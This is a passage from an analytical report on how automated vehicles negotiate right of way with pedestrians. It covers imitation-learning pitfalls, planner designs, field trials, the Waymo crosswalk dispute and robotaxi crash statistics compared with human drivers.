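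Pedestrians may take more advantage of automated vehicles as the vehicles prove reliable and people trust them more, starting with those who already take risks. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, asked 603 people when they would cross in front of a line of automated trucks. On average, they let about five gaps pass and accepted one of 5.35 seconds, which is not reckless. But people who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and those who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps.

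Pedestrians do not always want to go first, although the game of chicken assumes they do. The family in the Copenhagen account waved the car on, and so did some of the pedestrians Rasouli and colleagues recorded. A model in which everyone tries to save as much time as possible will overstate how often a cautious car gets stuck.

### Keeping traffic moving without a threat

How long a car that always yields gets stuck depends on how many people are crossing. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and all step straight out. Each needs about 3.2 seconds to cross the lane, and a stationary car needs about 1.7 seconds to reach a path three metres ahead, so the car needs a gap of about five seconds between one person stepping out and the next. If λ people arrive per second and the gap needed is *T* seconds, the average wait is:

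(e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ − *T*

| People crossing per minute | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s |
| 10 | 2.8 s |
| 30 | 17 s |
| 60 | 142 s |

A car that always gives way loses almost no time on a street where ten people cross per minute, but it waits more than two minutes where 60 people do. Because the car gets stuck only in crowded places, this delay is a poor reason to make it assertive everywhere.

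Crowded places are also where traffic lights make most sense, because a light gives each side a turn and the car can get through without threatening pedestrians. A light may also make the way the car drives less important. In a virtual-reality study with 30 people, *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, the effect of defensive or aggressive driving on pedestrians' trust depended on whether the crossing had a signal.

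Lights work only if people obey them, so some researchers and companies look to enforcement. In the pizza experiment, a police officer's presence cut the probability of crossing from 38% to 16%, even though the officer caught people only half the time. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no overall difference. Seeing another pedestrian walk out raised the probability to 74%, but that pedestrian had stopped the traffic, so following them was safe.

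Police can only penalise pedestrians for holding up automated vehicles if doing so breaks a rule, and a pedestrian at a zebra crossing or an unmarked California corner is usually entitled to go first. Some respondents to the law commissions proposed making it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle. Others objected that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road. The trend in the United States is towards fewer restrictions on pedestrians. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* lists Virginia, Denver, California and New York City among the places that have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. It argues for social disapproval instead, so that people come to see holding up a robotaxi as rude to its passengers. It offers no data to support this, but some of the players admitted their driving was unfair, which suggests that many people already partly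 agree.

Barriers would also work, but they would leave pedestrians worse off. Millard-Ball describes how a city could either remove crosswalks and fence off the pavement to keep traffic moving, or move cars to the edge of busy districts. Messages between vehicles may deter human drivers from bullying automated cars. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, found that such messages reduced drivers' intention to do so, but pedestrians have no equipment to receive them.

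At crowded crossings without lights, a car could let several people pass, sound a warning and then move off at walking pace, while still stopping for anyone who stays in its path. The Freight Transport Association made a similar distinction when it told the law commissions that edging forward might be acceptable among people who are moving, but not towards someone standing still. People willing to take turns would let the car through. Someone determined to block it still could, but the police can deal with that person, so the car would not have to threaten everyone else.

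## Building human-like yielding into driving software

A car that takes turns with pedestrians needs software that can decide, several times a second, whether to wait or move. Most driving software does this in steps. It uses cameras and other sensors to estimate where everyone is and how fast they are moving, then predicts where they will be over the next few seconds. It then chooses a speed profile, which is the car's planned speed at each moment of that period.

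A mistake in one step of the driving software carries through to the next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. At one intersection the Autoware car had a green light but stopped and held up traffic. Its prediction module did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car facing a red light would cross in front of the Autoware car.

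Engineers can write rules for choosing the speed profile, such as braking whenever someone at the kerb seems to want to cross and the car is less than five seconds away. They can also use imitation learning, which trains the software on recordings of human drivers, or interaction-aware planning, in which the software predicts how the pedestrian would respond to each possible profile before choosing one. Rules work well where the law is clear, because an engineer can program Rule H2 of the Highway Code directly and check that the car obeys it. They work less well in unforeseen situations, such as a family waving the car on.

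### Copying drivers who disagree

Imitation can fail when human drivers respond to the same situation in opposite ways. At a three-second gap, drivers in the Leeds simulator mostly slowed at around 0.05 or 3.61 metres per second squared. As a hypothetical example, suppose a set of recordings contains equal numbers of each, and an engineer trains a model to output the one deceleration with the smallest average squared error. The model would output about 1.83 metres per second squared, which matches neither group of drivers.

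If the model outputs either 0.05 or 3.61, it is exactly right half the time and off by 3.56 the other half, so the average squared error is 6.3. If it outputs the midpoint, 1.83, it is always off by 1.78, so the average squared error is only 3.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards 1.83, a value almost no driver chose. The table shows what each value means for a car travelling at 48 km/h, 40 metres from the pedestrian.

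| Deceleration (m/s²) | After one second | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 km/h, 27 m away | Passes at 47 km/h after 3.0 s |
| 1.83 | 41 km/h, 28 m away | Passes at 20 km/h after 4.2 s |
| 3.61 | 35 km/h, 28 m away | Stops 15 m short after 3.7 s |

The averaged car is the most dangerous of the three, because pedestrians can tell fairly easily what the other two will do. Its τ̇, the rate of change of its time to arrival, starts at −0.59, close to the −0.5 of a car that will just manage to stop. A pedestrian who watched it brake for 1.5 seconds and then took 3.2 seconds to cross would still be in the lane when it arrived.

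The car would stop if more than about 61% of the recorded drivers had braked hard, because their average deceleration would then exceed the 2.2 metres per second squared needed to stop. Extra information, such as whether the road has a zebra crossing, would also help because the model would then average over drivers who agreed more with one another. The problem is therefore worst where drivers disagree most, which is also where pedestrians most need a clear signal.

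The error can then grow. The model produces a new output a fraction of a second later, but after one second the car is travelling at 41 km/h. The recorded drivers were travelling at either 35 or 48, so the model has no example to copy. On real streets, drivers who brake moderately provide some examples between those speeds, but any small mistake can still put a car in a situation that is missing from the recordings because careful drivers avoid it.

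In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that models trained on large sets of human driving can handle a wide range of traffic, but argue that such data contain too few near-crashes to teach a model how people avoid crashes. Recordings from one place may also transfer badly to another. Jekl et al. make this point in *Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* about predicting pedestrians at unsignalised crosswalks, where behaviour varies with weather, time of day and local custom.

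### Repairing imitation

One repair is to have the model output several possible actions with a probability for each. In the illustration, it would give braking hard and carrying on a 50% chance each, and leave out the deceleration in between. The software then has to choose one action and stick with it. If it chose again at random every tenth of a second, the car would brake hard about half the time, which again averages out at 1.83. If it always took the likelier action, the car would always do what most drivers do in that situation. This repair removes the averaging, but the engineer still needs another way to choose between the actions.

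A second fix is to add a safety reward. After the model has learned from recordings, engineers let it drive in simulation and deduct points for collisions and near misses, so that it learns from situations the recordings lack. If the deduction is too small, the model saves time by driving in ways that cause collisions, and if it is too large, the car freezes. Whatever its size, the deduction makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out.

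A third repair is a hard constraint, which rejects any speed profile that breaks a fixed limit. A rule that the car must always be able to stop before an occupied crossing would reject the 1.83. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, argue that learned driving is not ready for real traffic without such safeguards, because nobody can guarantee how a learned program will behave. They were reviewing programs that learn by trial and error, but the objection applies equally to programs that learn by imitation.

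The car has to keep a minimum distance from the pedestrian, but until the person reaches the crossing zone, the software multiplies that distance by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much they want to cross. If the estimate is 0, the required distance is also 0. The estimate also decays while the person stands still, so that the car and the pedestrian don't wait for each other forever. With a decay setting of 1, it would halve in 6.6 seconds. An older person who takes longer to decide at the kerb would therefore lose protection.

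### Planning for the pedestrian's reaction

Interaction-aware planning accounts for how the car's movement will change what the pedestrian does. In a thesis, Hsu (2019) tested an early version on a real self-driving car. The software treated the pedestrian's intention as unknown and chose the car's movements accordingly. As the car and pedestrian worked out who would go first, the car's motion produced signals that nobody had programmed.

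Markus Amann and colleagues at Honda's European research institute went further in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*. Their planner chooses its braking in order to prompt a particular reaction. It first generates a large grid of candidates, each bringing the car to a certain point at a certain time as smoothly as possible, and discards those the car cannot physically follow. For each remaining candidate, it estimates the probability that the pedestrian will cross, using the time gap τ and its rate of change τ̇:

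probability of crossing now = 0.63 × Φ(τ) + 0.37 × Ψ(τ̇)

Φ(τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2(τ − 5)))

Ψ(τ̇) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.7(τ̇ − 0.5)))

Φ reaches one half at a five-second gap. Ψ reaches one half when the car brakes firmly enough that its time to arrival grows by half a second every second. The model assumes that the pedestrian makes a new decision once a second, so a clear signal has to last long enough to influence a decision. The planner then picks the candidate with the lowest total penalty for passenger discomfort, the car's lost time and the pedestrian's expected wait.

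Amann and colleagues worked through three cases with a car travelling at 36 km/h. At 30 metres, the planner kept the car at constant speed, because even strong, brief braking would have done little to make the pedestrian more likely to cross, while delaying the passengers and making them less comfortable. At 40 metres, the planner yielded, braking firmly enough for the time gap to start growing. The pedestrian would have taken too long to recognise gentler, steady braking that just stopped the car in time. At 90 metres, the planner predicted that the pedestrian would cross straight away and sped the car up slightly.

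This planner produces the early, exaggerated braking that pedestrians understand best, and only at the intermediate gaps where they would otherwise be unsure. It does not copy this behaviour from human drivers. It yields at 40 metres and not at 30 because of the weights that the engineers gave to comfort and waiting, so the choice reflects their judgement about courtesy.

The published total also has no penalty for a collision. At 30 metres, the formulas give about a 15% chance that the pedestrian steps out before the car arrives, even though the car isn't slowing. Another part of the software would have to respond to those pedestrians. Amann and colleagues present the planner as an addition to existing software, and they call the results preliminary because they come from calculations, not tests with participants. They also assume that the car knows the person wants to cross, which is often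 the hardest thing to find out.

Varga and colleagues tested a predictive planner with people and found it no better than simple rules. Participants stood in a darkened room facing a projected street, with a tracker at the waist. They moved a joystick to show how strongly they wanted to cross, so the software did not have to estimate this. The researchers compared three programs. A cautious one ignored the joystick, stopped for anyone near the road and waited a set time before moving. A rule-based one yielded when the joystick signal passed a threshold. The predictive one repeatedly calculated how the pedestrian would move and chose its acceleration to suit.

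The main measurements came from encounters in which participants deliberately hesitated, then either crossed first or let the car go. Afterwards, 24 people rated each program from 0 to 15 and named the one they found most appropriate.

| Program | Time when the pedestrian crossed first | Time when the car went first | Average rating | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 28.5 s | 29.7 s | 7.0 | 5 |
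| Rule-based | 18.9 s | 16.1 s | 11.0 | 14 |
| Predictive | 27.5 s | 17.2 s | 10.0 | 5 |

The predictive program did not differ significantly from the rules in time taken or in ratings, and some participants could not tell the two apart. Its average of 27.5 seconds includes a few very long encounters in which people hesitated partway across and the car kept adjusting its speed in response. Each was waiting for the other to act, and a planner that reacts to every movement can make this problem worse.

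The cautious program scored far better on average time to collision, at about 42 seconds against less than 8 for the others. However, the measure favours stopped cars because its formula assigns them a speed of 0.05 metres per second, which makes the time to collision long. Still, some people felt safest with the cautious program, and one described it as too slow but not wrong for normal traffic.

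Varga and colleagues suggest that prediction will be useful in more complicated scenes, such as ones with several pedestrians. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also tuned the rules and the planner by the same process, which may have made the two drive alike. For one pedestrian and one car, the results support the simpler program, which engineers can also check more easily.

### Doing what everyone else does

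An automated car could also copy the drivers around it while driving. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, propose "socially cohesive" cars, on the principle that if all the human drivers nearby are doing something, the automated car probably should too. In their best example, the car's sensors miss a stalled car, but every driver ahead swerves at the same spot, so the automated car swerves as well. It also moves over for an ambulance when other drivers do, without needing a rule about ambulances.

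The car works out what to copy by how much the other drivers agree. It scores each possible plan with its usual driving reward and then subtracts, for each aspect of driving such as speed or direction:

difference from the other drivers' average ÷ variance among the other drivers

When other drivers travel at the same speed but in different directions, their speeds vary little, so the automated car matches their speed and ignores their steering. Landolfi and Dragan concede that copying other drivers can lead to mistakes. In one simulation, three cars in a row left the motorway and the automated car followed them, although its own route went straight on. In their surveys, people tolerated such mistakes and preferred the cohesive car, even when the researchers left out the case where it avoided a crash.

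The principle fails badly at a crossing where nobody gives way, as at two of the Minnesota sites. Suppose every driver passes at about 30 mph, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The variance is 1, so the pull towards their speed is strong. At a crossing where half the drivers stop and half pass at 30 mph, the variance is about 45, and the pull is 45 times weaker. The car would therefore copy other drivers more closely where none of them yield than where some do. In the simulations of Landolfi and Dragan, the cohesive car also exceeded the speed limit because everyone else did.

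A one-way version, in which the car follows other drivers only when they are more cautious than its own plan, would keep most of the benefit. If the cars in the next lane all stop short of a crossing, they may be waiting for someone the car's sensors cannot see, and slowing down with them delays the car by a few seconds at worst. If they all drive past a person at the kerb, that is no evidence that the person doesn't want to cross.

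### Human models as tests

Models of human behaviour are also useful for testing software that engineers built in some other way. Unlike training on human driving, which gives the car drivers' faults, a test based on human behaviour allows the car to pass by driving better than people do.

Simulated pedestrians are one way to test driving software. Simple ones walk along a fixed path, so they are of little use for checking how a car copes with someone who hesitates or turns back. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained a more realistic one by trial and error, without recordings of pedestrians. It has human-like limits, such as imprecise distance perception and a delay before it starts to move. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. It earns points for reaching the other side and loses them for being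 slow, for near misses and, most of all, for collisions.

Ten kinds of behaviour known from earlier studies emerged from this training. The simulated pedestrian hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted shorter gaps after a long wait, and crossed earlier in front of cars that stopped further away. It collided with a vehicle in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts, while the default pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, did so in 23.3% of 2,000 attempts.

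Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian is still hit far too often to pass for a real person, perhaps partly because of the scoring. The scoring deducts 120 points for a collision and 0.2 for each second of delay, so being hit is only as bad as waiting ten minutes. Wang and colleagues also compared the direction of each effect with human data more than its size, and their pedestrian always crosses alone, at a marked crosswalk. These faults matter less in testing than in training. A car trained against such reckless pedestrians might learn to be needlessly timid, whereas engineers who use them only for testing can look at each collision and judge whether a real person would have walked into it.

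Liu and colleagues used human driving to set the difficulty of a test. For each scenario, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash and compared that with recordings of human drivers. High-risk cases required harder braking than 99% of the recorded drivers had used, and the team left out cases that required harder braking than any human had managed. The car could respond in any way that avoided a collision.

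Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crosswalk, but it hit one in 79% of runs where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. The researchers gave the software the exact position of every road user, so it did not fail to see anyone. This suggests that its yielding depended heavily on the markings, a typical weakness of written rules. At the crosswalk it was too cautious, usually waiting several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path. The paper gives the share of such runs as 71% in one passage and 93% in another.

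The team also tested the method on a real Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software, using a child-sized dummy on a robotic platform. The car stopped in all five tests. That is encouraging, but a car that failed one time in five would still pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

Engineers test how well driving software avoids crashes by comparing it with a reference driver, a computer model of a competent human placed in the same emergency. The robotaxi company Waymo (2022) described an early reference driver that it had deliberately made better than the typical driver. In June 2026, it introduced the successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Schumann and colleagues explain how the underlying model works.

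Like a pedestrian at the kerb, the modelled driver judges another vehicle by how fast its image grows, and misses growth that is too slow. It predicts several paths the vehicle could take, assuming at first that the vehicle will obey the rules. When events differ from what it expects, it accumulates "surprise", much as the pedestrian models accumulate evidence. Once the total surprise crosses a threshold, the driver makes a new plan to brake, swerve or both. It needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

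The team adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turned into the driver's path. The model closely reproduced the human responses there too. All three emergencies involved only vehicles, so the tests give little evidence of how well the model represents a driver who meets a pedestrian.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software and its earlier reference driver in simulations of real fatal crashes. In the 16 cases where the software got into a conflict, it cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the reference driver cut it by 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. Waymo designs both the software and the human model it is compared with, which is a reason for outsiders to check the comparison. They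 can now do some of that because Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use.

A crash in January 2026 shows why the starting point matters when comparing automated and human drivers. A Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a Santa Monica school zone, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's account, in which the child came out from behind an SUV, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that, based on its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

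The modelled human driver starts from the same position and speed as the car. If the car reacted in half a second and braked at 7 metres per second squared, the child was about 7.4 metres away when the emergency began, and the modelled driver took 0.8 seconds to react. At 12 mph, the same driver would have stopped about a metre short of the child. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so a careful driver might well have been going that slowly. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates danger, so it could in principle test the car's speed before the child appeared as well as its braking afterwards.

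## Driverless cars and pedestrians on real streets

Engineers can test their software on simulated pedestrians, but simulations cannot show how people on a street treat a car with nobody at the wheel. Researchers began studying this when California still required a human in the driver's seat of every self-driving car, so they hid the human from view.

### Cars that only seemed driverless

*Ghost Driver* describes a trial that Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues ran at Stanford University in the winter of 2015. The driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat, and the car had a mock laser scanner on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". At the exit of a campus car park, where cars cross a pavement and pedestrians have priority, the driver timed his arrival for the moment someone was about to cross. Cameras recorded 49 people there and another 18 at a traffic circle that many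 cyclists use.

On the first day the driver was cautious. On the second he approached faster, stopped later and, after stopping, briefly moved forward again as the pedestrian was about to step out. Only two of the 67 people filmed clearly avoided the front of the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day and looked for a driver to sort out the confusion. Others paused or slowed down when the car restarted.

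Rothenbücher and colleagues interviewed 30 people, of whom 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 believed the car was driving itself. The interviewees were forgiving, and one who was annoyed at the car for creeping forward said a human driver doing the same would have provoked a much worse reaction. The researchers conclude that designers may not need special signals to replace a driver's gaze, since pedestrians already manage without it at night.

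The trial had no ordinary car for comparison, and the pedestrians were at a spot on a Silicon Valley campus where they had priority. It still helps show when the missing driver mattered. People had little trouble with the empty seat while the car was stopping, but they started to look for a driver when it moved again after stopping. A human driver who rolled forward by mistake could have raised a hand and waited.

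In the German trial where only 18.7% of people recognised the car as automated, Harkin and colleagues (2025) watched pedestrians and cyclists at a junction with traffic lights while a car was turning. According to Lee and Domeyer, people started crossing sooner when the car seemed to have no driver than when it seemed to have one. They also turned their heads towards the apparently driverless car more often, both while crossing and afterwards, but did not report feeling less safe.

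Starting sooner suggests that pedestrians were at ease, but they also looked more, which suggests that they were wary or curious. Some of the looking was probably curiosity, because looking back from the far pavement doesn't make the crossing safer. Younger people and men looked back more than others.

It is odd that behaviour changed when only 18.7% of people recognised the car as automated. If they alone reacted, an average change of a tenth of a second across everyone would require an average change of about half a second among them. Other people may have sensed something unusual without concluding that the car was automated, or the hidden driver may have driven a little differently in disguise.

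Both trials suggest that most people can cross without seeing a driver when it is clear who has priority. Neither tested the ambiguous places where American drivers and pedestrians gesture most, so they do not show that a driver's signals are unnecessary there.

Lee and Domeyer conclude more broadly from this trial and two others that road users are less likely to treat automated vehicles differently when the vehicles behave like human-driven ones. That is plausible, but the trials could not show that human-like driving made the difference, because a hidden person always drove the car and there was no car that drove in some other way for comparison. The trials do show that people's behaviour changes only a little when the driver's seat looks empty but the car moves as a human would drive it.

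### Recordings of automated cars near pedestrians

Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, analysed recordings of cars driven by software, which twelve overhead cameras filmed at four junctions with traffic lights in Washington, DC. The data contain 28 automated-vehicle identifiers, and the automated cars made only left turns, up to four in a row. Four left turns usually bring a car back to where it started, so the identifiers may represent fewer than 28 cars, with some circling the block repeatedly.

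The automated cars braked smoothly along the curve of the turn. Human drivers braked harder and less predictably, often close to where people were crossing. Elayan and Kontar then looked for pedestrians who slowed down and sped up again while a left-turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 such hesitations, 14 near human-driven cars and nine near automated ones.

In several of these cases, pedestrians slowed as the automated car entered the junction, although it made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suggest that the car's smooth motion kept pedestrians from seeing that it would yield, while human drivers slowed visibly as they neared a pedestrian.

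The formula for τ̇, the rate of change of a car's time to arrival, shows how this could happen. Suppose an automated car has finished braking and is rolling at a steady 10 km/h, 12 metres from a pedestrian. Its τ̇ is −1, like that of any car that is not slowing. A human-driven car at the same distance, travelling at 20 km/h and braking at 2 metres per second squared, has a τ̇ of −0.22, well above the −0.5 of a car that will only just stop in time. The human-driven car is twice as fast, but the pedestrian can see much more easily that it is giving way.

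Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Tian and colleagues found that people tend to assume a slow car is yielding, which should have reassured the pedestrians in Washington. The Washington paper is also inconsistent about who braked first. It found that automated cars generally began to slow earlier than human drivers near pedestrians, but when discussing the hesitations it reports that human drivers often slowed earlier. Both could be true if the hesitations were exceptions, and since there were only nine, they may well have been.

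Readers also cannot tell from the nine cases which kind of car caused more hesitation per encounter, because Elayan and Kontar do not give the number of pedestrians who met each kind without hesitating. They report that only 1.63% of the moments when automated cars were near pedestrians or cyclists met their standards for safety, smooth interaction and traffic flow at once. Without the same figure for human drivers, this is weak evidence about automation.

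In 15 cases an automated car entered a crosswalk area while someone was still crossing. Human drivers did this more often, but they made up most of the traffic.

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, used a larger dataset, Argoverse 2, which contains 250,000 11-second driving scenes from six American cities. They looked for near-conflicts, in which a car and a pedestrian were on course to collide within five seconds and stayed that way for at least one second. They found 411 involving an automated car and 2,404 involving human-driven cars.

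Pedestrians walked at an average of 1.08 metres per second in near-conflicts with automated cars and 1.28 in those with human-driven cars. They also reacted sooner to the automated cars' movements. Pu and colleagues then trained one simulated pedestrian on each set of near-conflicts and generated 29,934 new encounters for each. The simulated pedestrians yielded in 46% of encounters with automated cars and 37% of those with human-driven cars. The researchers interpret this as greater caution towards automated vehicles.

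In each of these encounters either the car or the pedestrian gave way, so when pedestrians gave way more often, cars did so less often. The figures would be the same if pedestrians were equally cautious around automated and human-driven cars but the automated cars yielded less. The simulated pedestrians could not affect whether the cars yielded, because the cars followed recorded paths whatever the pedestrian did.

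The simulated pedestrians are also unconvincing in places. The one trained on human-driven cars averaged 2.17 metres per second, a jogging pace, when the team placed it in front of automated cars. For the one trained on automated cars and placed in front of human-driven cars, the team reported a 14.7% fall in average speed, but their published averages of 1.28 and 1.20 differ by only about 6%.

A more basic problem is that Pu and colleagues label as automated the car that carried the recording equipment, which does not establish that software was driving it at the time. Pedestrians may have recognised it as a test vehicle from the sensors on its roof, so the speeds and reaction times could show how people respond to an odd-looking car. They are weak evidence about how people respond to software's driving.

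Pedestrians started sooner in Germany, hesitated in Washington and walked more slowly in the Argoverse scenes. The three studies differ in crossing type and the car's appearance, and none recorded enough automated cars to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of automation.

### The crosswalk dispute in San Francisco

In December 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo replied that its cars take into account signs that a person intends to cross. Fowler noted that California law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk.

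They were partly arguing about different moments. The law most clearly protects a person who has stepped into the road, while Waymo's answer mostly concerns people standing at the kerb. But cautious pedestrians stay at the kerb until a car stops. If the software does not count standing there as a clear sign of intent to cross, it will drive past them as many human drivers do.

Waymo's reply also undermines an assumption of Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford, who argued that pedestrians need not give a robot "the look" because software follows set rules and staring cannot shame it into stopping. If the software uses signs of intent to decide whether to yield, then posture, gaze and a foot off the kerb can matter as much as they do with a human driver. Pedestrians would be worse off than with a human driver in one respect, because they have had no chance to learn which signs the software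 responds to.

A dozen failures to yield would be a terrible record in twenty encounters but a good one in two hundred. Human drivers set a low standard, since only about one in seven yielded in the Austin trial. Fowler's recordings can't show whether Waymo's cars yield more often than the drivers around them, but repeating the Austin trial in San Francisco and counting automated and human-driven cars separately would.

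### "Confidently assertive" driving

In 2025 Waymo said it had changed its cars' driving to a style it called "confidently assertive". It argued that a car that is too passive holds up traffic, and that other road users can more easily predict a car that drives as they expect. This argument is milder than the one from game theory, that a car must pose some threat to get past pedestrians at all.

Observers in San Francisco noticed Waymo's cars creeping forward at crosswalks before the pedestrian in front of them had finished crossing. Critics objected that the company was giving its software the bad habits of human drivers.

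Creeping poses little danger because a car rolling at 2 mph that reacts in half a second can stop within about half a metre. But pedestrians cannot know that it will stop. From the crosswalk, it looks like the car at Stanford that restarted just as people were about to cross, and those people paused in front of it.

The car also gains little by creeping forward. If it creeps at 2 mph for the last two seconds of a pedestrian's crossing, then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to 25 mph, it will be about 0.6 seconds ahead of a car that waited at a standstill and then accelerated in the same way. On a quiet street, that is a small benefit compared with the worry it causes someone who is still in the road.

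Creeping is more useful at a busy crossing, where it can show the next person at the kerb that the car is about to go. However, the person still crossing is nearest to the car and most likely to feel threatened. Software could reduce this problem by making the car creep only when that person has left the car's lane and someone else is approaching the kerb.

Waymo's second reason, predictability, supports copying how promptly drivers set off more than copying how seldom they yield. People expect a driver to pull away promptly once the road is clear, so a car that hesitates puzzles them. They also expect some drivers to pass them at a crosswalk without stopping, but a car that stops doesn't confuse them.

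### Robotaxi crashes involving pedestrians

Waymo's running comparison of its cars with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. Its cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have been in 93 such crashes over the same distance, so its cars had 93% fewer.

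| Crashes in which anyone was injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

Waymo calculates its human benchmark by dividing the number of crashes police recorded in the areas where it operates by the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury figures because, by a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police.

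Without Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63 and the reduction from 93% to 89%, which would not change the conclusion. Chance adds a little more uncertainty because there were only seven crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is probably between about 84% and 97%. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

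The benchmark represents the average driver, while the standard in British law is a careful and competent one. Waymo concedes that it has no mileage figures for attentive, sober drivers alone. But even if careful drivers had only a quarter as many crashes that injured pedestrians as average drivers, they would have had about 23 over the same distance, more than three times as many as Waymo's cars.

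In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), an outside team at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar overall result using a different method. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving automated cars to the federal regulator, while many human drivers never report real crashes. The team therefore read the companies' accounts of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human at the controls, which left 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged only 22% of these serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report.

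Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, as Smart Cities Dive reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the crosswalk dispute arose.

This comparison is more independent than Waymo's own, but not fully independent. The mileage data came from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough, and Waymo's page quotes an IIHS officer under the heading of its safety research partners. Deciding which crashes to count was also subjective, but all three researchers took part and settled disagreements by discussion.

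One company's record does not apply to automated cars in general. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that helped end other companies' programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Later, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, probably worsening the injuries. A human driver who felt the impact would have had a strong reason to stop and look.

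### Cars hit from behind

The most common serious objection to cautious software is that a car braking for a pedestrian can be hit by the car behind. The crash data allow a partial test of this.

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The share is large mainly because Waymo's cars are rarely in other kinds of injury crash. Per mile, they were in about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers would have been. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

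Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human-driven cars the two are equally common.

Abrupt braking could produce a ratio like that. Jang looked for signs of this and found none, since automated cars were standing still at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65%. That is not a strong test, because a car that stopped suddenly a second before impact also counts as standing still.

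Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts of crashes and found a reason to be cautious about them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the written account in only seven of them. The companies' wording seems to have influenced the model, even though it was told to ignore blame.

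None of these figures shows how many rear-end crashes began with a car stopping for a pedestrian. If a robotaxi stops for someone at a crosswalk and a van hits it from behind, Teoh and colleagues count that as a rear-end crash, not a pedestrian crash. If at least eight of Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes happened while a car was yielding to a pedestrian, Waymo would have had more injury crashes from yielding to pedestrians than from hitting them. Researchers could check by reading the 88 crash accounts.

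If yielding does cause rear-end crashes, the remedy would be to brake earlier and more gently, which gives the driver behind more time. Early braking also helps the pedestrian, so the needs of the driver behind and the pedestrian conflict only over how hard the car should brake.

### Whether assertive driving changed the record

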